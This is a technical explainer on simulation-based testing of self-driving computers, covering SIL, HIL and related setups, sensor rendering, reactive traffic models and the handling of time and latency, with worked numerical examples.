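# Software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop testing of self-driving computers

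## What is under test, and the range of test setups

A computer controls a self-driving car's steering, acceleration and braking. Before the car drives in traffic, engineers test that computer and its programs against a simulator, a program that imitates the car and its surroundings. In software-in-the-loop (SIL) testing, the programs run on ordinary computers, such as servers in a data centre, and the simulator supplies everything else, including the car's body, its sensors, the street and the people on it. In hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing, the programs run on the same computer that the car will carry, and the simulator has to keep up with it in real time. The "loop" is a cycle in which the simulator receives a steering or braking command, moves the virtual car, computes what the sensors would register from the new position and sends that back to the programs, which issue the next command.

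The driving software is the set of programs that turn sensor data into steering, throttle and brake commands. It runs on hardware in the car called the driving computer.

Road driving alone cannot thoroughly test a self-driving computer or its software, mainly because there are too many situations to try. In *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021) cite a calculation of 10³¹ possible test cases for one example set of traffic scenarios. A method for reducing that number still left about 120 million. They warn that such figures rest on many assumptions, but even a much smaller number would be too many for test drivers. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, their guidance for vehicle makers and approval authorities, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) note that simulated tests repeat exactly, endanger nobody and can run faster than real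 time. However, the maker has to show that the simulated evidence can stand in for the real test. For every setup, it therefore matters what a pass does and does not show.

### From camera frame to steering command

For each frame, the image sensor in a forward-facing camera collects light for a few milliseconds and sends raw brightness values over a cable to the driving computer, where a dedicated circuit turns them into a colour image. Perception software, today usually a neural network, finds the lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights in the image and combines them with data from radar and, on many cars, lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses). Other sensors measure the car itself, for example its wheel speeds and rate of turn.

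Perception software describes the surroundings as a list of objects with positions and speeds, along with the course of the lane. Planning software predicts where the objects will go and picks a path and a speed for the next few seconds. Control software converts the path into a steering angle and an amount of throttle or braking. It often runs at a higher rate than the cameras. In *FaultGene* (2026), a paper on testing driving software under faults, the cameras deliver 10 frames a second and the software issues 100 commands a second.

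The driving computer sends its commands as short messages over the car's data network, commonly a CAN bus (Controller Area Network, a pair of wires shared by many control units). A controller in the steering system reads its message and drives an electric motor that turns the front wheels. The brake controller builds up pressure at the brakes. The tyres respond, the car moves, and the next frame shows the road from a slightly different position.

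Some developers replace the separate modules with one end-to-end network, which maps sensor data directly to a path or to commands. Such a network has no object list to fill, so its simulator must produce complete sensor data. In a modular system, the simulator can instead give the planning software a list of objects and skip the images. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (Fei, Andersson and Tingberg, 2024) describes a Volvo Cars toolchain that worked this way. The toolchain's sensor models output objects directly and account only for the sensor's field of view and for objects that hide one another. Testing this way exercises planning and control but does not show whether the real perception software would have found the objects.

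### Open and closed loop

Lane keeping shows why closing the loop matters. Suppose a human drives down the exact centre of a straight lane at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) while a camera records. In an open-loop test, engineers play the recording to the driving software and compare its steering with the human's, but the software's decisions can't change the recording.

Now give the software a small flaw, a tendency to head half a degree (0.0087 radians) too far to the left. Let *y* be the car's distance to the left of the lane centre in metres, and let the software choose its heading relative to the lane, in radians, by the rule

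heading = 0.0087 − *k* × *y*

where *k* is the strength with which it steers back towards the centre. In the recording *y* is zero in every frame. The open-loop test therefore registers the same half-degree error whatever the value of *k*.

In a closed-loop test the heading changes *y*, because the car moves sideways at 25 times the heading. With *k* = 0 the software never corrects the drift, so the car moves left at about 0.22 metres per second. If the car is 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane, it crosses the line after about four seconds. With *k* = 0.02 the drift slows as *y* grows and stops about 44 centimetres from the centre, still inside the lane. The open-loop test gives both versions the same mark. It can also be too harsh, penalising software that merely returns to the centre a little later than the human did.

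Open-loop tests are still useful because they are cheap, can use real sensor data, and can answer questions for which feedback matters little, such as whether the software detects a pedestrian. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, also distinguish the two types of test by whether the simulated surroundings respond to the tested system's actions. They do in a closed-loop test but not in an open-loop test, for which the regulation gives the example of a system facing a recorded traffic situation.

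### The setups, from model to road

The same regulation defines most of the setups in use. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the approval rules in March 2026 but did not change these definitions.

Model-in-the-loop (MIL) testing comes first. Engineers try out an algorithm in a high-level modelling tool on a general-purpose computer before they write the final code. SIL testing replaces the model with executable code, which may be very close to the final version but still runs on general-purpose computers. Results can change between the two stages because the arithmetic changes. *An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (2025), a study of control systems, describes the usual procedure. The MIL stage computes with floating-point numbers and stores the results as reference values. Engineers then compare these with the results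 of the SIL stage, which uses the coarser fixed-point numbers of the target processor. Neural networks go through a similar conversion. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed practitioners at nine companies, one of whom reported that models can behave differently after engineers convert and optimise them for a vehicle's limited computing resources.

The EU regulation does not define processor-in-the-loop (PIL) testing. In PIL testing, engineers compile the code for the processor that the finished product will use, run it on that processor and connect it to a simulator. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) explains that testing the processor alone can measure timing and the use of computing resources, but engineers need a simulator to observe how a series of decisions plays out.

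Under the EU regulation, hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the inputs and outputs of one sub-system of a particular vehicle, with its final hardware and software, to a simulation. For a self-driving car, that sub-system is the driving computer, and the simulator has to send data through the connectors that the cameras and data network would normally use.

Vehicle-in-the-loop (VIL) testing puts a complete, moving car into a partly virtual world, on a test track or an indoor test bed. For example, a car might brake on an empty track for a pedestrian who exists only in the simulator. The car's motion, steering and brakes are then real. In proving-ground tests, a real car drives on a closed track without public traffic, and dummies usually stand in for other road users. On a public road everything is real, but engineers cannot repeat a situation at will.

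The table labels each part of a setup as simulated, emulated or real, the three terms Steimle and colleagues use. An emulated part is a physical stand-in, such as a balloon car with roughly the dimensions of a real one.

| Setup | Driving software | Computer that runs it | Sensor data | Steering, brakes, car body | Road and traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Model of the algorithm | Ordinary computer | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
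| Software-in-the-loop | Real code | Ordinary computer | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Processor-in-the-loop | Real code, compiled for the target processor | Real processor, often on a development board | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real | Real driving computer | Simulated; a few real sensors on some rigs | Simulated; real parts on some rigs | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Real | Partly or wholly simulated | Real | Real track or test bed, simulated traffic |
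| Closed track | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real track, emulated or staged traffic |
| Public road | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real |

People use these terms less consistently than the table suggests. Steimle and colleagues reviewed several ways of classifying test setups and found that the criteria "vary from author to author". The meaning of HIL varies most. *FaultGene* describes its rig as HIL. The rig connects an Nvidia Jetson, a small general-purpose computer for robots and similar devices, to a workstation running CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Under the classification in the spacecraft *Practical Framework*, this rig would count as PIL, because HIL requires real sensors and actuators. It would also not meet the EU definition, because a general-purpose module is not the final hardware of a specific vehicle. In the car industry, HIL commonly means the real driving computer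 plus a simulator, with or without real sensors. VIL has other names too, and Jon Quigley, a testing engineer who writes in Automotive Testing Technology International, prefers "vehicle integration".

Two setups that are both called SIL can contain very different simulators. Steimle and colleagues give the example of one with a simple model of the car's motion, which treats the two wheels of an axle as one, and another with a model of all four wheels. The simple model may be accurate enough for a gentle lane change but not for an emergency swerve. They therefore argue that engineers should match each test case to a specific configuration, with its particular models and parts, rather than to a general method such as "SIL".

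Quigley describes testing as a series of increasingly realistic steps. Engineers debug a lane change with another car cutting in on SIL, check its timing and network traffic on HIL, run it with a real car on a track and finally confirm it on the road. The practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed described a less fixed order. Eight of the nine spoke of a range of setups from model to vehicle, but they chose among them according to the evidence they needed and went back to earlier ones when the software or the scenarios changed. Seven of the nine came through the researchers' own contacts, so the sample does not represent the industry well. Still, the practitioners' account makes sense for software that changes every few weeks.

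### Where hardware-in-the-loop came from

Engineers used HIL long before they needed it for self-driving cars. Missile launches and first flights of aircraft are expensive and hard to repeat, so aerospace engineers put the guidance or flight-control computer on a bench and fed it sensor signals from a simulated flight. Car makers later adopted the method for engine controllers and anti-lock brakes. An engine controller uses readings such as crankshaft position, air flow and temperature to time fuel injection and spark. On a HIL bench, the simulator models the engine with equations and generates the matching voltages and pulses. Engineers can then disconnect a sensor, or demand full throttle at minus thirty degrees, without an engine or a cold chamber.

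The signals in such a test carry far less data than a self-driving car's cameras produce. A common type of crankshaft wheel has 58 teeth, so its sensor produces 5,800 pulses a second at 6,000 revolutions per minute. A front camera with 8.3 million pixels, 12 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second produces about 3 billion bits a second, and a self-driving car has several cameras.

The content of the signal is harder to reproduce than its volume. A formula gives the correct voltage for a temperature sensor, but rendering software can only approximate the picture of a wet street at dusk, and a neural network may react to differences that a person would never notice. Two practitioners in the study by Song and colleagues named lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour among the effects that are costly or difficult to reproduce. The correct response is also harder to define. An engine controller's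 specification fixes the injection time for given conditions, but a driver can handle a cut-in acceptably in many ways, so engineers have to judge the whole drive by collisions or lane departures.

The device on the bench has also changed, from engine controllers to driving computers. An engine controller runs a fixed schedule of short calculations, and engineers know fairly well in advance how long each one takes. A driving computer runs large neural networks alongside many other programs, and its computing time can vary from frame to frame. Engineers therefore have a strong reason to test the real computer, which requires the simulator to produce images as fast as real cameras do. Research rigs often reduce the load. The *FaultGene* workstation, with a single graphics card, supplies either six 480p streams or three 720p streams at 10 frames a second. The three 720p streams total about 28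 million pixels a second, a ninth of what the single 8.3-megapixel camera above would deliver. Passing a test on such a rig shows that the software can drive on those images at that rate, but not whether a driving computer would keep up with a full set of production cameras.

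## How a decision is fed back to the simulator

The simulator has to turn each of the driving software's decisions into a new situation, whether the software runs on a server or on the car's own computer. To do this, it keeps a world state, which holds the map and the position, speed and heading of the tested car and every other road user. The world state also includes traffic lights and weather in simulators that model them. Each pass around the loop advances the world state by one simulation step, a fixed slice of simulated time that is often 50 milliseconds.

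### One cycle, step by step

AlpaSim, an open-source research simulator from NVIDIA, runs each stage of the pass as a separate program. NVIDIA lists a central runtime and services for the driver, renderer, traffic, controller and physics. Radiance Fields' *NVIDIA Unveils AlpaSim at CES* describes the sequence. The runtime sends the current world state to the renderer, which computes what the tested car's cameras would record, and to the traffic simulator, which moves the other vehicles and the pedestrians. The driving software receives the images and returns a planned path. A controller follows that path with a simplified model of the car, and a physics module keeps the car on the road surface. The runtime stores the result as the new world state, and the renderer uses it to draw the next images.

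Separate programs also save time. While one graphics processor draws a street, the driving software can work on images from another, so AlpaSim runs many virtual drives side by side. This works because each drive's simulated clock can pause while the driving software computes, a mode known as lockstep. The runtime logs each drive, and a separate module scores it afterwards. During NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), a public competition for driving software, the organisers found errors in how they scored cars leaving the road and planned to rerun only the scoring, not the drives.

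### A braking car in numbers

Suppose the tested car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a lorry stands 40 metres ahead. The driving software commands braking at 6 m/s². With a step of 50 milliseconds, a simple vehicle model computes

new speed = 20 − 6 × 0.05 = 19.7 m/s

distance = 20 × 0.05 − ½ × 6 × 0.05² ≈ 0.99 m

The lorry is now 39.01 metres away, and the renderer draws it about 2.5 percent wider in the next frame. The driving software receives that frame, commands further braking, and the cycle repeats. After 67 steps, or about 3.3 seconds, the car has stopped 33.3 metres from where it began to brake.

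If the first braking command arrives one step late, the car continues at 20 m/s for 50 milliseconds and covers 1.00 metre instead of 0.99. It is then 0.3 m/s faster than a car that braked on time, and it stays 0.3 m/s faster until that car has stopped. The late car needs 34.3 metres to stop, and it is still moving at about 3.5 m/s, or 12 km/h, when it reaches the place where the other car stopped. Every further step of delay at this speed adds another metre. AlpaSim lets engineers insert artificial delays to study such effects.

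The way the simulator calculates motion within each step also affects the result. A cruder simulator might move the car at its old speed for the whole step and only then reduce the speed. Each step would be wrong by less than a centimetre, but over the whole stop the errors would add up to half a metre, the same error that half a step of delay would cause.

Both equations also assume that the brakes deliver 6 m/s² at once. Real brakes need time to build up pressure, and steering needs time to turn the wheels, so better vehicle models include these lags. *DynLimit* (2026), a benchmark for driving near a car's physical limits, uses a virtual 1,500-kilogram car whose steering has a time constant of 0.05 seconds. After a small steering request, the wheels cover about 63 percent of the requested change in the first 50 milliseconds. They cannot turn faster than 0.8 radians per second, so their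 angle changes by at most 0.04 radians, or 2.3 degrees, in one 50-millisecond step. *DynLimit* deliberately does not match the model to any existing car, so that every candidate program drives an identical vehicle. Such a model can be used to rank programs, but not to predict whether a particular car would complete an emergency swerve.

### Commands, paths and how often they change

In the braking example, the driving software sends a command at every step. End-to-end networks more often produce a path, so the simulator needs a rule for how much of it to drive before requesting a new one. In *RECAST* (2026), a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives, a controller follows the first few points of the path, and then the planning software receives fresh input and plans again.

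The interval between plans differs from test to test. *Instant NuRec* (2026) describes 20-second drives in AlpaSim in which the software replans every 500 milliseconds. *Lao Siji* (2026), a report on a competition entry, describes a track that runs at 10 cycles a second. A configuration that NVIDIA supplies for its Alpamayo 2 Super driving model runs at the same rate. A car at 20 m/s covers 10 metres between plans at the slower rate and 2 metres at the faster one. If a child steps off the kerb just after a plan is complete, the slower test can delay the car's response by up to half a second, even if the software needs far less time.

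A simulator that accepts a path also needs a controller to follow it. This is often not the real car's controller, so the real car's control software goes untested. The substitute controller can also affect the result. In the AlpaSim competition, teams may submit their own values for some of the controller's settings, so a team's score depends partly on how well it tuned a component that would not be in its car.

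### Object lists or sensor data

The simulator can send data to the driving software at several points, and the test does not cover anything upstream of the chosen point. The table shows the usual choices for a modular system.

| Simulator supplies | Software that runs | Left untested |
|---|---|---|
| List of objects with positions and speeds, plus the map | Prediction, planning, control | Image processing, detection, tracking, combination of sensors |
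| Finished colour images, lidar points, radar detections | Perception, prediction, planning, control | Conversion of raw sensor signals into images and points |
| Raw brightness values, lidar and radar data as the sensors send them | The whole chain from signal conversion to control | Lenses, image sensors, lasers and antennas |

Many tests of modular software use object lists because they take little computation. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) introduced the nuPlan benchmark, which gives planning programs the positions of surrounding road users but no sensor data. In *RECAST*, the planning software can receive either the states of other road users with a map, or images from the same virtual scene. Running one scenario both ways can help engineers locate a fault. If the car collides when using images but not when using the object list, the planning software is probably sound.

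The main danger of an object list is that it can be more accurate than real perception software. If real software running at 10 frames a second loses a pedestrian for three frames, the car drives for 0.3 seconds, or 6 metres at 20 m/s, as if the road were clear. A perfect list has no such gap unless engineers add one. It may also include a pedestrian hidden by a parked van, giving the planning software a warning that the real car would not get. The Volvo toolchain described earlier avoids this second error by removing hidden objects.

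Sensor data brings such mistakes into the test but also introduces new ones. Camera images and lidar points have to describe the same scene, or the software that combines them will receive conflicting data. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a simulator for end-to-end driving software, computes both from one shared 3D model. It then cleans up the camera images with a neural network, which could in principle shift a car in the picture without moving its lidar points. The measured shift had a median of 0.05 pixels, far too small to matter. Finding the cause of a collision is harder. When the software receives an object list, a collision suggests a fault in planning, control or the simulated traffic, but when it receives synthetic images, errors in those images may also be the cause.

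### Why a recorded drive stops working

Recordings avoid synthetic pictures, but they only work while the tested car stays where the recording car was. Suppose the recording car drove at a steady 20 m/s with another car 30 metres behind it at the same speed. In the test, the driving software slows to 15 m/s because a pedestrian is standing close to the kerb. The car behind follows its recorded positions, so it continues at 20 m/s, closes the gap at 5 m/s and hits the tested car after about six seconds. Within a few seconds, the tested car is also 10 metres behind where the camera took the next frame, so that frame shows the pedestrian too close or not at all.

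Simulated collisions of this kind are common. Li and colleagues ran four driving programs with replayed traffic, and 39 to 47 percent of the drives ended in a collision. In most of these, a recorded vehicle hit the tested car. Nearly all of those impacts came from behind, and only 6 percent followed braking harder than 4 m/s², so the tested car had rarely done anything extreme. When the same vehicles were allowed to brake for the tested car, collisions that were not its fault fell from 195 to 9 in 656 drives, while collisions that were its fault went from 113 to 139, a change that could be chance. The ranking of the four programs stayed the same, although programs next to each other in the ranking were too close to tell apart. Replay may therefore be good enough for choosing between programs, but it is a poor guide to why they crash.

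Replay can also hide faults. *SimNet* (2021), an early study of learned traffic, tested one planning program with both replayed and reactive traffic. Rear collisions fell from 60 with replayed traffic to 2 with reactive traffic, while cases of excessive passivity rose from 32 to 124. Some of that rise may come from drives that no longer ended early in a rear collision, but the rise of 92 is more than the original 60 collisions. Replay probably hid some of the passivity because recorded cars ahead move off on schedule whatever the tested car does, and an overcautious program can simply follow them.

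Benchmarks differ in how much feedback they give the driving software. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review, classes the first version of the NAVSIM benchmark as open-loop. In that version, the software plans once from recorded images, and the benchmark rolls the plan forward for a few seconds without giving the software new input or having the traffic respond. NAVSIM's second version adds one more round, with synthetic images that depend on the first plan. Bench2Drive, which runs in CARLA, is fully closed-loop and has traffic that reacts. AlpaSim computes new images for every position, but on the competition track that *Lao Siji* describes, the other road users still replay the recording, so the track is closed-loop for the cameras but open-loop for the traffic.

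### Three sources of camera images

A simulator must make new pictures to show the road from positions where no camera has been. CARLA does this with a game engine. Artists build 3D models of streets, cars and people, and the engine computes the light that reaches each pixel. Engineers can place the camera anywhere, change the weather, repeat a scene exactly and get the true position of every object. However, the models are expensive to build, and the pictures do not look like photographs, which can make driving software perform badly. A steering network tested in *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) failed all three runs on CARLA's images but completed all three on images rebuilt from a real drive.

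NuRec, the NVIDIA software that AlpaSim uses by default to produce images, reconstructs a real drive. It builds on 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a huge number of soft, partly transparent blobs, each with its own position, shape, colour and opacity. Starting from a rough version, an optimisation program renders the scene from each position where the real camera took a picture, compares the result with that picture and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. Vehicles get their own groups of blobs, so the simulator can move them separately from the background. The renderer can then draw the street from half a metre to the left of the original camera position.

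AlpaSim came with about 900 such scenes of 20 seconds each. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) reports that the company also made NuRec generally available in March 2026, which lets developers bring in many more drives. Fitting every scene separately takes a lot of computing. *Instant NuRec* replaces the fitting with one pass through a neural network, and five versions of the driving software ranked in the same order with either method. Comparing the two reconstructions doesn't reveal errors they have in common, however.

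Any reconstruction contains only what the cameras recorded, so it lacks the far side of a parked van if the car never drove past it. As the tested car moves away from the recorded path, the pictures gradually blur and develop holes, which makes it hard to say when a test has stopped being valid. Li and colleagues set a limit for each driving program by checking how far off the path its own object detection still worked. The limit was 3 metres to the side for UniAD and 2 metres for VAD. They also distrusted any step in which the car's heading differed from the recording by more than 10 degrees. By this standard 78 percent of all steps were trustworthy, but with reactive traffic only 64 percent of the collisions that were the tested car's fault happened in such steps. The other 36 percent might have come from driving errors or bad pictures, so the researchers reported them separately.

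Generative video models can fill in what the cameras missed. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (June 2026) describes a model trained on about 21,000 hours of driving video. It starts from a first picture and a text description of conditions such as weather and time of day. It then generates each new stretch of video from these, the frames it has already made, and a simple drawing of the scene for every coming frame, with lane lines and boxes for vehicles and people. Engineers can ask for snow or put a strange obstacle on the road, which a reconstruction of a dry street does not allow. In NVIDIA's tests, OmniDreams video stayed more realistic than NuRec video when the car moved far from the recorded path, but the two were about equal near the path. The measure compares the overall look of the videos with real ones, so a convincing picture of a building that does not exist can still score well. For the objects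 that matter to driving, the test depends on how faithfully the model fills in the boxes and lines of the drawing.

The one-camera version of OmniDreams generates 68 frames per second on a single GB300, an NVIDIA processor for data centres. The four-camera version generates 105 frames per second for each camera, or about 420 in total, on 16 of these processors. Both versions run faster than real time, since the video plays at 30 frames per second.

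OmniDreams generates frames in chunks. The one-camera version makes 8 frames at a time, enough for 267 milliseconds of driving, and the four-camera version makes 16, enough for 533 milliseconds. Before generating a chunk, the model needs the positions of the tested car and all other road users for every frame in it. A new decision can therefore change the picture only at the start of the next chunk, which happens 3.75 times a second with one camera and about 1.9 times a second with four. Adding processors shortens the wait for each chunk but doesn't change how much driving it covers.

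If a pedestrian steps into the road in the first frame of a 16-frame chunk while the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the remaining 15 frames show the car continuing on its old path, whatever the driving software computes in the meantime. Braking begins 533 milliseconds later, after the car has travelled 10.7 metres. With an 8-frame chunk, the car travels 5.3 metres before braking. With a simulator that renders a new picture every 50 milliseconds, it would travel at most 1 metre. The delay is short if the pedestrian appears in the last frame of a chunk, so a test result can depend on where in the chunk an event falls.

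NVIDIA's engineers considered letting the driving software keep making decisions within a chunk, without new pictures, and generating the video afterwards. This requires software that can handle images older than its latest position, which is common in commercial systems and less common in research models, according to the report. It would also put the pictures out of order in the simulator's timeline. For AlpaSim, they chose to fix the paths before generating the video. When they compared OmniDreams with NuRec on 501 scenes, they slowed the driving software to one plan every 533 milliseconds in both. Four versions of the software ranked in the same order in both simulators by total collisions and departures from the road. The result supports using OmniDreams to rank software that replans about twice a second, but does not cover software that responds to every frame.

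Simulator builders have also begun to combine the methods. NVIDIA trained a version of OmniDreams to repair NuRec images, and Li and colleagues use a smaller network for the same purpose. The geometry still comes from the real street, and the generative model only has to restore its appearance. This is sensible as long as the repair does not remove or invent anything the driving software needs to respond to.

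### How simulated traffic reacts

New pictures solve only half of the problem with recordings, since the other road users have to respond to the tested car as well. A common way to make vehicles respond is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from traffic research that nuPlan, *RECAST* and Li and colleagues all use. It gives each car an acceleration from its own speed *v*, the gap *s* to the vehicle ahead and the speed Δ*v* at which it is closing that gap:

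acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

*s*\* = *s*₀ + *v* × *T* + *v* × Δ*v* / (2√(*a* × *b*))

Here *v*₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, *a* the strongest normal acceleration, *b* a comfortable braking rate, *s*₀ the gap at standstill, *T* the time gap the driver keeps, and *s*\* the suitable gap at the current speeds. In the earlier example, the follower is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres behind a tested car that has slowed to 15 m/s. With *v*₀ = 25 m/s, *a* = 1.5 m/s², *b* = 2 m/s², *s*₀ = 2 m and *T* = 1.5 s, the suitable gap is about 61 metres. The actual gap is about half that, so the follower brakes at about 5.3 m/s² and avoids the collision.

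The simulated follower reacts immediately, because its formula has no reaction time. A human driver might need a second to notice, and in that second the gap would shrink by another 5 metres. The formula also leaves out drivers who look at their phones. Replayed traffic therefore leads to too many collisions being attributed to the tested car, while formula-driven traffic can hide the danger of braking sharply without a reason, which could cause a rear-end collision on a real road. Both effects probably contributed to the fall from 195 collisions to 9 in the tests by Li and colleagues. Few of the 195 followed hard braking, so most attentive human drivers would likely have avoided them too, but the remaining 9 don't show how often real followers would fail.

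The formula also controls only speed along a given path, so a car that follows it brakes for an obstacle but never swerves or changes lanes, and it cannot negotiate at a junction. Researchers therefore train neural networks on recorded traffic to predict how surrounding vehicles will move. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six such models respond to a car that departs from the recording. In its 2,636 scenarios, the tested car turns, shifts sideways or changes speed differently from the original driver. Replaying the recorded traffic produced a collision in 83 percent of them, but this rate does not represent ordinary driving because the scenarios were chosen so that surrounding vehicles would have to respond. On average, 0.98 vehicles per scenario hit the tested car through their own fault under replay, compared with 0.14 for the three best models and 0.62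 for the worst.

Those models do much better on the usual measure of quality, which is how closely their traffic resembles the recording. In that test the model controls every vehicle, including the one that stands in for the tested car, so it can make them all avoid each other. One model, TrajTok, then had about 0.01 such collisions per scenario, against 0.14 when the tested car moved independently. Zhang and colleagues also found that models that imitated the recording better did not reliably react better. CATK, a refined version of the SMART model, imitated recorded traffic slightly more closely but responded to the tested car slightly worse. Developers who choose a traffic model by its realism score may therefore get one that has rarely had to deal with the unexpected driving that occurs in tests of new software.

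A simulated vehicle can avoid a collision and still react unrealistically. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the simulated vehicles moved in ways that real ones can. They found impossible accelerations at a rate of about 10 percent for SMART and CATK and 3 percent for TrajTok, compared with 0.2 percent in the recordings. If a simulated car avoids a collision by braking harder than any tyre allows, the test counts the tested car's dangerous cut-in as safe. Most of the models reacted better when they replanned more than once a second, although very frequent replanning let small errors build up in some of them. OmniDreams limits how often the surrounding vehicles can replan, because their paths, like the tested car's, have to stay fixed for a whole chunk.

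nuPlan leaves pedestrians and cyclists out of its reactive traffic because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model", so a recorded pedestrian crosses at the recorded moment even if the tested car is now in the way. Other simulators use a trigger that starts a pedestrian when the car comes within a set distance. Li and colleagues found that their trigger also fired for a car on a parallel road. Their own simulated pedestrians wait at the kerb and step out at random, at a rate that depends on factors such as the gap to the approaching car, the waiting time and whether there is a marked crossing. If the rate is 0.5 per second, a pedestrian has a 39 percent chance of stepping out within one second. The researchers estimated the effects of most factors from recorded crossings, but drivers gave way so rarely in the data that the effect of giving way had to be assumed. In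 their tests, these pedestrians entered the road earlier in 92 percent of cases when the tested car gave way.

The choice of simulated traffic can change the test results for the same software. When Li and colleagues replaced their traffic with a few vehicles that follow the car-following formula, about half of the drives changed from collision to no collision or the reverse, whereas only 5 to 6 percent changed when the same test was repeated. UniAD's score rose from 0.44 to 0.59. Because the replacement traffic was also thinner, the experiment does not separate the effect of the formula from the effect of having fewer cars. Li and colleagues have not tested whether their own reactive traffic matches real driving, so neither score can be taken as the one UniAD would get on a real street.

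## How software-in-the-loop tests handle time

The simulator's clock can also change the result of a test. On the road, time passes while the driving software computes, but in a SIL test, engineers choose whether simulated time passes during the computation.

### Stopping the clock

In lockstep, also called synchronous mode, the simulator's clock pauses after every step until the driving software has responded. The CARLA Leaderboard, a widely used set of driving tests, works this way, and so does Bench2Drive, which builds on it.

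A lockstep test pauses the simulated car while the driving software computes, so it scores the software as if it answered instantly. If the software needs one second per decision, a car travelling at 20 m/s on a real road covers 20 metres while the software processes an image. In a lockstep test with 50-millisecond steps, the same software makes 20 decisions per simulated second instead of one, each from an up-to-date image.

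Some driving models are this slow. In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) timed Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA model with ten billion parameters that writes out a short chain of reasoning before it plans a path. One decision took 717 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card and 3,770 milliseconds on NVIDIA's small Jetson Thor computer. At 20 m/s, a car travels 14 metres in 717 milliseconds and 75 metres in 3,770. If the model plans the same paths on both machines, a lockstep test gives both the same score.

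Stopping the clock has large advantages, though. The speed of the test computer no longer affects which image a command responds to, so engineers can repeat a failed drive and look for the cause. The simulation can also run slower than real time when the software is heavy. In *Patronus* (2026), CARLA and a compressed Alpamayo 1.5 shared one consumer graphics card, and each simulated second took about two real seconds. With light software and simple graphics, a simulation can run faster than real time.

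Many drives can run side by side, so the time per step determines how much computing time a large test needs. *FlashDrive*, an accelerated version of Alpamayo 1.5, cut the time for one AlpaSim step, including rendering, from 1,150 to 463 milliseconds. At ten decisions a second, a 20-second drive would take 93 seconds instead of 230. Running 433 such drives would take about 11 hours on one graphics card instead of 28, or about 1.4 hours on eight cards.

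The accelerated model also had a lower collision rate in 100 AlpaSim scenes, 0.15 compared with 0.19 for the original. If the simulation clock paused while each version computed, the higher speed cannot explain the difference. It could come from the shortcuts that save time, which also change the planned paths slightly, or from chance, since there were only 100 scenes.

### Letting the clock run

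In free-running mode, also called asynchronous mode, simulated time keeps advancing while the driving software computes its response. Slow software therefore acts on old images, as it would in a real car. *DriveWLA* (2026), a paper on an end-to-end driving model, compares this mode with lockstep on the same 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator built from reconstructed streets. The model scored 41.5 in lockstep and 29.4 in free-running mode. A full cycle took 1.73 seconds on average, but that includes rendering the images, which a real car doesn't do. Part of the drop may therefore come from the test setup rather than the model.

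Free-running tests are also hard to repeat. If another program briefly slows the graphics card, the virtual car reacts later and may crash in a drive it would otherwise have completed. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, decided against CARLA's free-running mode for their study of delays in driving software. In this mode, CARLA produces frames at high speed without sharing a clock with the software. Frames can get lost or overflow their buffer, and the whole run may fail. The next run may lose different frames.

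### Lockstep with added delay

Several research groups therefore still stop the simulation clock while the software computes, but add the computing time to the simulation as a delay. The simulator waits for the decision, moves the world forward with the old command still in force, and then applies the new one. A pause on the test computer can't cause lost frames, but the car still reacts late.

The simplest way to simulate latency is to add a fixed delay. *SWIFT* (2026) held the old steering, throttle and brake commands for 100, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds on Bench2Drive, and scores fell steeply at the longer delays. *LAVQA* (2025) applies the idea to cars that ask a remote human for help. The virtual car follows its normal planning software until the operator's answer arrives, then carries out the answer. *LAVQA* uses lockstep so that its runs can be repeated exactly.

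Ji and colleagues use the software's actual computing time instead of a fixed delay. Their "real-time synchronous" method, published in January 2026, times each decision and converts the result into a number of decisions that the software has to skip:

*n* = max(0, int(*t*/Δ*t*) − 1)

Here *t* is the measured time, Δ*t* is the simulation step, and "int" drops everything after the decimal point. Whenever *n* is above zero, the car keeps its old command for *n* + 1 steps. In the paper's example, a decision takes 0.13 seconds and the step is 0.05 seconds. Dividing gives 2.6, which int cuts to 2, so *n* = 1. The software skips one decision, and the car keeps its old command for two steps, or 0.10 seconds.

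The real delay was 0.13 seconds, so the method leaves out 0.03 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 0.6 metres. Rounding up would have been safer, because the simulator can only apply a new command at the start of a step, and the first step after 0.13 seconds begins at 0.15 seconds.

Once the software skips a decision, the error is always less than one step, so it hardly matters for very slow models. For example, the method counts a 717-millisecond decision as 700 milliseconds. The error matters more for software that is almost fast enough for a car. A decision that takes 0.099 seconds gives *n* = 0, the same as one that takes no time, although a car at 20 m/s would travel nearly 2 metres in those 0.099 seconds. Shorter steps reduce the error. With a step of 0.025 seconds, the method would hold the old command for 0.125 seconds in the 0.13-second example.

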